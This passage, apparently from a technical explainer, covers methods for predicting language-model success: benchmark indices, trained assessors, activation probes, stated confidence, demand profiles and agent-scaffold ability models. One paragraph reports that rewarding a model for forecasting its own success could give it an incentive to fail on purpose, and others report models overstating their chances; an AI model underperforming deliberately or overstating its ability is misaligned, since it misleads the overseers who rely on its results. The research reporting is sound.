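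In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its models were improving faster than before. The calculation included about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The recent rate of improvement came out at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the researchers split the timeline.

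According to the card, most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, so its score had a large margin of error. Under the formula, a small change in a score near 100% corresponds to a large change in capability. On the imaginary benchmark with a steepness of 3, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.01 units of capability, and a rise from 98% to 99% to 0.23 units. At the rate of 0.55 units a year that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated for the leading models, 0.23 units is about five months of progress. A few wrong answer keys could shift the estimate by that much.

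Benchmarks that are too hard cause the opposite problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Anthropic also warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones, because only a few models and benchmarks link its internal results to outside data. The greatest uncertainty in its scores comes from the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the new model look stronger or weaker. To estimate the margin of error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the score depends on individual benchmarks in Anthropic's collection, but a collection chosen with different priorities could change the score more.

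## Training a second model to predict failures

Plain IRT cannot predict anything about a question until other models have answered it. An *assessor*, a separate predictor trained on a subject model's past successes and failures, gets around this by learning from features of the question. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the concept and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. They write it as

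$$\hat R(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

where $\pi$ describes the system, $\mu$ is the problem and $r$ is the result. Every past result serves as a training example.

### Building an assessor

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the subject model on a few thousand questions that were not in its training data, and mark every answer.
2. Describe each question with a list of numbers, such as its length or its demand levels.
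3. Set aside a fifth of the questions and train a classifier on the rest to predict the marks.
4. Forecast the results on the questions set aside, and compare the AUROC, Brier score and calibration with those of a constant forecast.

The questions used to train the assessor have to be new to the subject model. If the subject model had memorised the answers, the assessor would overestimate how often the subject model can answer a user's questions correctly.

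Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built what they believe was the first assessor for language models. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models on data wrangling, converting untidy entries such as dates and phone numbers into a standard format. They described each question by simple yes-or-no features, such as whether the text starts with a digit or contains a dot. The assessor was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees.

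On the GPT-3 results, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916. GPT-3's confidence, read from its output probabilities, had a higher AUROC of 0.929, but measuring that confidence requires running GPT-3. The assessor, a forest of decision trees, needs about 1,400 comparisons per forecast, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

The 0.916 overstates the assessor's ability, because the test pooled prompts with zero to ten worked examples. In earlier tests, the largest GPT-3 got 56% of such tasks right with one example and almost 90% with ten, so an assessor can rank many pairs correctly using only the number of examples in the prompt. The assessor would be less useful to someone who always supplies three examples.

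The assessor's Brier score was 0.135, compared with 0.110 for GPT-3's own confidence, and about three-quarters of that gap came from the assessor's poor calibration. Testers can fix this part fairly easily by comparing the forecasts with observed success rates on some extra questions and fitting a correction curve.

This assessor covered all 26 models, so its inputs included each model's identity and size. Removing both lowered its AUROC to about 0.87. An assessor for a single model needs only features of the question and can specialise in that model's weaknesses. An assessor shared across models has more data to learn from and may be of some use for a new model.

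An assessor also differs from a *checker*, which has the easier job of judging an answer the subject model has already given. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used the internal state of Llama-3-8B to tell whether a finished statement was true, with 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies. That result is not evidence that anyone could have predicted whether the model's answer would be true before it answered. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) falls between the two, because it makes its forecasts while the model is still working through a mathematics problem.

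### Choosing the inputs

| Input | Access needed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Length and word counts | The question's text | Almost nothing |
| Text embedding | The text and any embedding model | One short call |
| Fine-tuned language model | The text and a model that can be trained further | One pass through that model, after an initial training run |
| Demand levels | The text, the rubrics and a capable rater | 18 ratings, one for each rubric |
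| Internal activations | The subject model's weights | One pass of the subject model over the question |
| Stated confidence | Permission to prompt the subject model | One short answer |

Word counts are a crude but necessary baseline, because a more complex assessor that cannot beat them is gaining nothing from its other inputs. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one question and rare in the others. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used it to predict success on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For the three weakest models, its AUROC was about 0.85, close to the result from the models' internal activations.

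Embeddings and fine-tuned language models pick up more of a question's meaning, but they make it hard to see why the assessor predicts a failure. Demand levels are easier to interpret, since a forecast of failure may come with, say, a level of 5 for logical reasoning. But Tešić and colleagues point out that the most effective training methods still do not show how each feature affects the forecast. In the ADeLe study, Zhou and colleagues compared assessors that use demand levels, embeddings and a fine-tuned model, and found that demand levels had the biggest advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

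Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Like stated confidence, they come from the subject model itself, but only people with the model's weights can use them, and outside testers don't have the weights of most commercial models.

### What activations reveal before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict if it will answer a question correctly, before it starts answering. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the activations at the question's last token, then let the model answer and graded the result. All the questions were open-ended, so guessing rarely helped.

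Their predictor is a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It averages the activations for the questions that the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The direction from one average to the other is $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

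where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. Its second activation makes no difference, because the two groups have the same average there. The score isn't a probability, so anybody who needs one has to add a calibration step.

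The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. They compared it with an assessor that used text embeddings, also trained on TriviaQA, and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Activation probe | Embedding assessor | Stated confidence |
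|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The embedding assessor did better on trivia, and a more flexible version of it reached 0.86. The probe did clearly better on other factual questions. On simple sums, the embedding assessor did worse than guessing, so what it had learned from the wording of trivia questions was misleading there. Some individual models were exceptions. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

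None of the three methods predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning with numbers may involve different internal mechanisms. But the probe worked well on simple sums, so the difficulty seems to come from problems that take several steps rather than from numbers. At the end of a word problem, the model may not yet have done the computation that determines whether it will answer correctly.

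The test conditions may also have contributed. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than similar models solve when they write out their reasoning, so they probably wrote out little or none.

Training on mathematics helps somewhat. A probe trained on GSM8K classified about 66% of the problems correctly, while the one trained on trivia managed 50%. These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, which would make 50% the same as guessing. So the activations contain some information about success on word problems, but not along the direction that predicts success on trivia.

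The probe worked well when trained on only 160 trivia questions, and training on 2,560 matched the results from the full set of about 48,500. The strongest evidence for a general signal came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose probes transferred between the most datasets. It was the only model of that size in the study, so the results cannot show that larger models generally have a clearer signal.

Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. The probe gave these questions its lowest scores, below those for questions the models tried to answer and got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe measures confidence. It also means that some of the probe's success could come from predicting when a model will decline to answer, which is less useful than predicting confident mistakes.

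Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on mathematics and code and got better results. For two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84. But for a small general Qwen model, question length predicted success better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

The most important finding is that the linear probe became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. Moving GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe misses. The figures are noisy, since the model rarely failed and one of the three datasets in the average, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems. Still, a drop makes sense because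 the longer a model reasons, the more its success depends on what happens after the probe takes its reading.

They also compared what is hard for a model with what is hard for people, using about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics contest. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the problems' difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. Part of this difference arises because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from five attempts, which allows only six possible values, while the student difficulties came from a large number of test-takers.

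### Asking the model itself

A simpler idea is to ask the subject model how likely it is to succeed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained Anthropic models to estimate the "probability that I know" the answer to a question before giving an answer. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the models did this satisfactorily on familiar kinds of question but had trouble with new kinds of task.

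Later results have mostly been worse. In *No Answer Needed*, several models' stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on some datasets, the score for stating the same number every time. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill at a task from a description of it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that models systematically overestimate their chances of success, and cites an earlier study of coding tasks that found the same for every model it tested.

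Much of the older research on confidence doesn't apply to this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) notes that researchers have usually asked models to judge answers they had already written, and have paid much less attention to estimates made before attempting the task.

*Blind Spots* (2026) collects such estimates by showing the model only the task instructions and asking for its probability of success. The researchers ask five times and compare the average answer with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. *Overconfidence* is the forecast minus the success rate, averaged over tasks. A model that forecasts 80% on average and succeeds 55% of the time has an overconfidence of 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from every forecast would correct this average error but leave the ranking of the tasks unchanged.

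Asking models how much effort a task would take, or how able they are to do it, may improve the ranking. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that these reports predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. The advantage was largest for open models and harder tasks.

A model may have the relevant information even when its self-report is poor. With the same models and questions, the activation probes did better than stated confidence on most datasets. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes related research in which a model's internal state favoured the correct answer to a question that the model consistently got wrong.

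*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for preferring an outside predictor even if self-reports improve. The first is that training on human feedback has made well-calibrated models less calibrated. The second is that rewarding a model for accurately forecasting its own success gives it an incentive to fail on purpose when it is unsure, because that makes its results easier to predict. A separately trained assessor creates no such incentive. It can still use the model's self-reports as an input and learn, for instance, that a report of "90% sure" from this model usually corresponds to a 60% chance of success.

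### Choosing what to predict

"Success" needs a definition before training starts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of its attempts. If success means that the most common of five answers is right, the chance of success is 68%, assuming the wrong answers are all the same. If success means that at least one of the five is right, the chance is 99%. An assessor trained on the last definition would greatly overestimate the chance of success for a user who asks only once. For agents that work in many steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recommends predicting whether the whole task will succeed instead of whether the current step is correct, because there may be several acceptable next steps.

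The *loss* is the penalty that training tries to minimise. For results that are either right or wrong, the usual choices are squared error, as in the Brier score, and logarithmic loss. Both are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, but logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. When the model fails, raising the forecast probability of success from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the squared error only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic loss from 2.3 to 4.6. Logarithmic loss is therefore a sensible choice if the assessor's near-certain forecasts matter most, though it also makes training more sensitive to wrongly marked answers.

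When results are a matter of degree, there is more to decide. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, asked whether an assessor should always train on the quantity that its users care about. Take a program that predicts households' energy use, and an assessor that has to predict the program's squared error for each household. The assessor can train on squared errors directly. It can also train on a *proxy*, another measure of the same error, and convert its forecasts afterwards. One proxy they tested is the logistic error

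$$L = \frac{2}{1+e^{-B|e|}} - 1$$

where $e$ is the program's error and $B$ is set so that an average-sized error gives 0.5. If the average error is 2 units, errors of 1, 2 and 20 units become 0.27, 0.5 and 1.0. Their squares are 1, 4 and 400, so an assessor trained on squares would concentrate on the rare huge error, which may be a fluke that no feature could have predicted.

The comparison covered ten datasets with numerical answers, each with the results of 255 prediction programs. For predicting squared error, the logistic proxy won eight more comparisons than it lost. Assessors that learned whether a program's forecast would be too high or too low, as well as by how much, were worse at predicting the size of the error. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, which pulled the assessors' predictions towards zero. On ten classification datasets, the logarithmic score was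 the best proxy.

These experiments measured only how well the assessors ranked cases, and a proxy that improves the ranking can still give the wrong amounts. If a household's error is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average error is 5, which converts to a squared error of 25, but the true average squared error is 50. The experiments also used only tables of data and small prediction programs, not language models. Answers marked right or wrong need no conversion, because 0 and 1 stay the same when squared. The study therefore matters most for language-model tasks with graded results, such as essay marks or toxicity scores.

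### How assessors mislead

An assessor's AUROC can overstate how useful it will be, for example when test questions have leaked into its training data. If 26 models answer the same 1,000 questions and a tester splits the 26,000 results at random, nearly every test question will also appear in the training data with another model's result. The assessor can then memorise which questions are hard. *Reject Before You Run* prevented this by keeping all the results for a question on the same side of the split. Testers can detect the problem by splitting the data again by question and checking whether the AUROC falls.

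Leakage can also come from the subject model's training data. It shows up as forecasts that match results on old questions but are too high on questions published after the model's release. Lugoloobi and colleagues guarded against this on LiveCodeBench by splitting the problems by date.

Marking errors are harder to notice. Suppose a marking program expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2". The assessor will learn to predict failure on questions whose answers are fractions. Because the same program marks the test questions, this mistake raises the AUROC. Somebody can discover it only by reading a sample of the answers for which the assessor confidently predicted failure and finding that many are correct. Random marking errors lower the AUROC. If 5% of the marks are wrong at random, even a perfect assessor will appear to make mistakes, and its forecasts for questions the model is certain to answer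 correctly will settle around 95%.

A limit on answer length can cause a similar problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a four-billion-parameter Qwen model would solve each of 444 LiveCodeBench problems, and reached an AUROC of 0.881. The model could write no more than 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some of its failures may be programs that were cut off. In that case, the probe would partly be predicting how long a solution has to be.

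Assessors also rely on shortcuts, such as recognising which dataset a question comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 20 of 100 on another. An assessor that only identifies the benchmark, and forecasts 0.9 or 0.2 accordingly, has an AUROC of 0.85 on the combined questions and is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC within each benchmark is 0.5. Reporting the AUROC for each dataset separately or testing on a dataset left out of training reveals the shortcut.

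Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in activation probes. Probes trained on the smaller datasets learned directions that were mostly unrelated to one another, although each probe worked reasonably well on its own dataset. If all the probes had found a general signal of correctness, their directions should have been similar. The direction learned from TriviaQA worked best on other datasets, probably because TriviaQA's questions are so varied that they have few patterns to exploit.

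Testers who suspect a particular shortcut can measure how much it contributes. Di Cicco got an AUROC of 0.657 from prompt length alone, then estimated how each activation varies with length, subtracted that part and retrained the probe, which still reached 0.842. Length therefore explains only a little of the probe's success. But Di Cicco did not test word counts, which did about equally well when Lugoloobi and colleagues used them on the same benchmark with other models. The probe may therefore be detecting either something about the model's own abilities or the vocabulary of hard programming problems.

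## How the predictors compare on unfamiliar tasks

An assessor that has learned the vocabulary of hard programming problems is useful only while new questions resemble the old ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how much less accurate three kinds of assessor become when the questions change, using ADeLe's 16,108 rated questions and the results of its 15 subject models.

### The experiment

Each subject model had three assessors of its own:

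- One was a random forest with 19 *demand features*: the 18 demand levels from GPT-4o and the unguessability score.
- Another was a random forest with *word embeddings*. It used GloVe, a method from 2014 that gives every word a fixed list of numbers, and averaged these lists over the question.
- The last was Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which the researchers fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

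On familiar tasks, the test questions were new but came from tasks in the training data. The two harder settings held out whole tasks or whole benchmarks. No setting held out a subject model. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand features | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.75 (0.037) |
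| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.48 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.043) | 0.79 (0.075) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On held-out benchmarks, the demand features gave the best ranking for all 15 subject models. Their advantage in calibration was larger, with forecasts off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

Models with higher success rates count more in the averages, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. The weighting makes the most difference for the word embeddings on held-out benchmarks, where the unweighted average is 0.52 instead of 0.48.

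Some of the held-out material also resembled the training data. Fourteen of the 63 tasks are subjects within MMLU-Pro, so an assessor tested on its biology questions had usually been trained on questions in the same format from other subjects. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine sources, and six of them are tests about time from a single collection, so holding out TimeQA still leaves TempReason and TimeDial in the training data. Forecasts for work that resembles none of these benchmarks will probably be less accurate than the last column suggests.

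### What an AUROC of 0.75 means

Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 tasks, and someone has time to check 20 answers. Checking 20 at random would find about 4 of the failures. Checking the 20 with the lowest forecast chance of success would find about 9 if the predictor's AUROC is 0.75 and about 11 if it is 0.84. These last two estimates assume that the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

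Finding nearly all the failures takes much more work. To catch 18 of the 20, the person would have to check about 68 answers if the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.75, 54 if it were 0.84, and 90 without forecasts. An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for leaving the rest unchecked if failures are serious.

### Why demand features hold up better

Word embeddings mostly capture what a question is about. Suppose a model does well on the textbook chemistry in MMLU-Pro but badly on ChemLLMBench, where it has to design molecules and predict reactions. An assessor trained on embeddings without ChemLLMBench has learned to associate chemical vocabulary with success, so its forecasts for the new questions will be far too high. A demand level is supposed to mean the same thing in every benchmark. If the new questions have high levels for knowledge and reasoning,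 an assessor trained on demand levels can predict failure from the model's results on other questions with high levels, whatever their subject.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the other assessors' losses to accidental patterns in the training data. An assessor that relies on such patterns can have an AUROC below 0.5 if words associated with success in the training data are associated with failure in the new benchmark. This seems to have happened to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' embedding assessor, which was trained on trivia and scored 0.44 on simple sums.

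The test design can also produce scores below 0.5. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on benchmark X and 40 of 100 on benchmark Y. An assessor that learns only the average of its training data will forecast 0.4 for X, because it trained on Y, and 0.9 for Y, because it trained on X. Its AUROC on both benchmarks together is 0.23. The effect is much weaker with 20 benchmarks, but it doesn't disappear, because leaving out an easy benchmark always lowers the average of the rest. If the published AUROCs combine all the benchmarks in this way, some of the drop to 0.48 comes from the test design. The embedding assessor fell below 0.5 for exactly the seven subject models that answered more than 60% of the questions correctly.

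GloVe is also a weak baseline. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than A" get the same average vector. Embeddings from modern language models do better elsewhere. In *Agent psychometrics* (2026), they reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on held-out coding tasks, although those tasks came from the same benchmark as the training data. The 0.48 is therefore evidence only against GloVe. Still, when Shang and colleagues used newer embeddings to rank questions for a single model, the results were mostly close to guessing on a new group of questions.

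Some of the demand features' advantage comes from using ratings by GPT-4o, which is much more capable than an eight-billion-parameter model. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, for a fairer comparison with the fine-tuned Llama.

| | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand features rated by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
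| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

With the small rater, the demand features are worse in two settings and only slightly better on held-out benchmarks, though their calibration error there is still far lower (0.042 compared with 0.121). So the rubrics seem to help mainly with calibration, while much of the better ranking depends on a strong rater. Fine-tuning a stronger model might close the gap in ranking, but the study didn't test this.

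### How much of the profile is necessary

Zhou and colleagues also trained assessors on parts of the demand profile and on simpler ratings. The table gives the average AUROC of each version.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 features | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broader features | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The 6 most useful features | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
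| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The six most useful features are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. Together they predict performance on held-out benchmarks almost as well as all 19. That result is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the six using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later held out. The most useful features also differ between model families. Volume is among the top ten for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for the DeepSeek ones, so a shortened profile that suits today's models may not suit later ones.

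An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, so benchmark results are predictable in good part because of features that have little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are meant to test. Removing these three from the full set of rubrics lowers performance by only 0.01 to 0.02, because unusual and long questions also tend to have high levels on other rubrics.

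The last row of the table is the most surprising. When GPT-4o simply rated difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5, the AUROC was only 0.03 lower on held-out benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and on the held-out benchmarks it ranked questions about as well as the fine-tuned Llama. (The captions of the two held-out tables for this rating appear to be swapped in the supplement, but the averages differ by only 0.005.) The rating did this well even though its scale allows only five different forecasts, which creates many ties and pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Giving GPT-4o a written rubric for overall difficulty made the predictions worse, with an AUROC of 0.66 on held-out benchmarks.

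The full profile is still better than the single rating, with less than half the calibration error on held-out benchmarks (0.037 versus 0.090). It also shows which demand is likely to cause a failure. But someone who only wants to rank unfamiliar questions can get most of the benefit from one short prompt.

### Why reasoning models are harder to predict

The averages hide a large difference between reasoning models and the others. These are the AUROCs for six of the subject models:

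| Subject model | Share of questions correct | Full profile, familiar tasks | Full profile, held-out benchmarks | Single rating, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek 32B (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek 14B (reasoning) | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
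| DeepSeek 7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On held-out benchmarks, the full profile has an unweighted average AUROC of 0.70 for the six reasoning models in the study, compared with 0.69 for the single difficulty rating. For the other nine models, the averages are 0.77 and 0.68. The 18 rubrics therefore improve the ranking a lot for ordinary models but hardly at all for reasoning models. The leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models, so 0.70 is probably a better guide than 0.75 to how well this method would rank unfamiliar tasks for them.

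Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few extremely hard questions to show where strong models fail. This may partly explain the result for o1, which got only 16% of the questions wrong, but it doesn't explain the results for the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek 14B and GPT-4o have nearly the same success rate, but the AUROC fell by 0.14 for DeepSeek 14B and by only 0.06 for GPT-4o. The AUROC also fell by 0.14 for DeepSeek 7B, which failed almost half the questions.

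Another possible reason is that reasoning models' failures depend on the demands in a more complicated way. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forest with logistic regression, which only adds up the effects of the features, the AUROC on held-out benchmarks fell from 0.83 to 0.81 for GPT-4o and from 0.71 to 0.61 for o1. A complicated pattern is harder to learn from a few benchmarks and less likely to fit a new one. Similarly, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that linear activation probes became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer.

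The reasoning models also answered with some randomness, which the researchers set to the minimum for the other models. The randomness makes individual results noisier, but it affects familiar tasks as well, so it can't explain why the AUROC fell so much on new benchmarks. The same is true of marking errors, which the researchers found in 2 of the 100 answers they checked.

Zhou and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of questions would make predictions as accurate on new tasks as on familiar ones. They have not tested this, but one result is consistent with it. A single assessor trained on the results of all 15 subject models had 15 times as much data as the separate assessors for each model, but its AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.74, no better than theirs. The extra results all came from the same questions, so adding more of them does not seem to help.

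### What the forecasts cost

| | Training, for each subject model | Forecasting one new question |
|---|---|---|
| Demand features | 4 seconds on a laptop processor | 18 ratings from a capable model |
| Word embeddings | 160 seconds on a laptop processor | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 300 hours on one V100 GPU | One pass through an eight-billion-parameter model |

The 4-second figure excludes GPT-4o's 289,944 ratings, which took up to 1,000 tokens each, or up to 290 million in total. Zhou and colleagues give no price for this. The ratings describe only the questions, so the same ratings were used for all 15 subject models and can be reused for later ones. Fine-tuning must be repeated for each subject model, which takes about 4,500 GPU-hours for all 15.

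Running the subject model on the full collection takes from a few GPU-hours to thousands, depending on the model's size, whichever assessor the tester chooses. The smaller version of the collection reduces this to about a third.

Demand features are the expensive option for someone with one new question. Eighteen ratings can take up to 18,000 tokens, while the ordinary subject models in the study could use at most 2,000 to answer. It may be cheaper to run the model and check its answer than to predict whether it will be right, unless the run is expensive or a wrong answer does immediate harm. The six-feature version needs only five ratings, because unguessability doesn't require a rater.

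### Evidence from other tests

The people who designed the rubrics also ran the comparison and chose the baselines. Two later studies test similar ideas, but both share authors with the ADeLe paper, so neither is an independent replication.

Tešić and colleagues used the demands of each situation in the Melting Pot contest for cooperating agents to predict the agents' scores. They tried three assessors and their own measurement layouts. Both methods beat a forecast based on the average score for most entries, but not for two of the weaker ones. Predictions were poor for several other entries, and the researchers drew ability profiles only where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They suggest that the demands may have left out something that affected the agents' results.

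One thing that demand profiles leave out is *propensity*, or what a model tends to do as opposed to what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model will choose the $500 and a very cautious one the $10, even if both can do the arithmetic. More ability never lowers the predicted chance of success in the usual formulas, but here a model can have too much caution or too little. The researchers therefore multiply two S-shaped curves:

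$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, and $a$ is the steepness of the curves. The constant $A$ makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the range. The chance is about 50% at either limit. In the example, the range runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of caution.

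Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate these limits and prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted results on held-out tasks, and combining them with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. But the researchers deliberately wrote easy questions so that propensities would decide the results, and they say other factors usually dominate on typical datasets. Adding propensities would therefore probably improve ADeLe's predictions only slightly. Propensities may matter more for tasks that depend on judgment, such as deciding whether to answer when unsure.

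In a stronger test of demand features, outside researchers would compare them with modern embeddings and a larger fine-tuned model, using recent reasoning models as subjects. They would also hold out entire collections of benchmarks, so that the training data contained nothing closely related to the test benchmarks.

### Choosing an approach

The choice of method depends on what data a tester has and whether a forecast needs an explanation.

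| Approach | What it needs | What it explains | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | One model's results on a benchmark | Nothing about individual tasks | The average on similar questions |
| Ability profile compared with a demand profile | Rubrics, a rater and one model's results on rated questions | Which demands exceed the model's abilities | Success on any rated task, but less accurately than a trained assessor |
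| Item response theory | Many models' answers to the same questions | How hard each question is for those models, and how able each model is overall | Results on questions that other models have answered |
| Assessor with demand features | Rubrics, a rater and one model's results on thousands of rated questions | Which demands tend to go with failure | New questions and tasks well; new benchmarks less well, especially for reasoning models |
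| Assessor trained on question text | One model's results on thousands of questions | Very little | New questions of familiar kinds well; new benchmarks with poor calibration |
| Activation probe | The model's weights and results on at least a few hundred questions | Whether the model's internal state carries a signal of success, but not what causes failure | Factual questions, including some new kinds; problems with many steps less well |
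| Stated confidence | Permission to prompt the model | Very little | Success on some kinds of question, but often hardly better than guessing |

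## Predicting success on long tasks done by agents

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes. Its *scaffold* is the software that gives it tools and instructions. The same model may fix a bug with one scaffold and fail with another, so a forecast has to account for both the model and the scaffold.

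The wording of a task also reveals less about its difficulty. A coding agent may get a two-line bug report but have to find the fault among thousands of files. Its *patch*, the change it makes to the code, counts as a success if it passes hidden tests, which sometimes check for behaviour that the report doesn't mention.

Testing agents on long tasks is also expensive. According to *Agent psychometrics*, testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, costs $350 to $500. Predicting an agent's success on a long task is therefore more likely to save money than predicting success on a short question.

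### Separate abilities for the model and the scaffold

*Agent psychometrics*, from April 2026, keeps the Rasch formula but splits the agent's ability into two terms:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - b_j)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of the language model, $\theta_s$ that of the scaffold, and $b_j$ the difficulty of the task. A fit to four coding benchmarks gave Claude Opus 4.5 an ability of 2.61, and the scaffolds Claude Code and Terminus 2 abilities of −0.71 and −0.49. On a task of difficulty 1.9, Opus 4.5 would therefore have a 50% chance of success with Claude Code and a 55% chance with Terminus 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose ability is 3.66, would have a 78% chance with Terminus 2.

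The split lets the researchers combine results from different leaderboards. The same model-scaffold pair rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do. The split also allows forecasts for untested pairs if the model and the scaffold each appear in the data with other partners. A model that is not in the data has no $\theta_m$, so the formula cannot score it.

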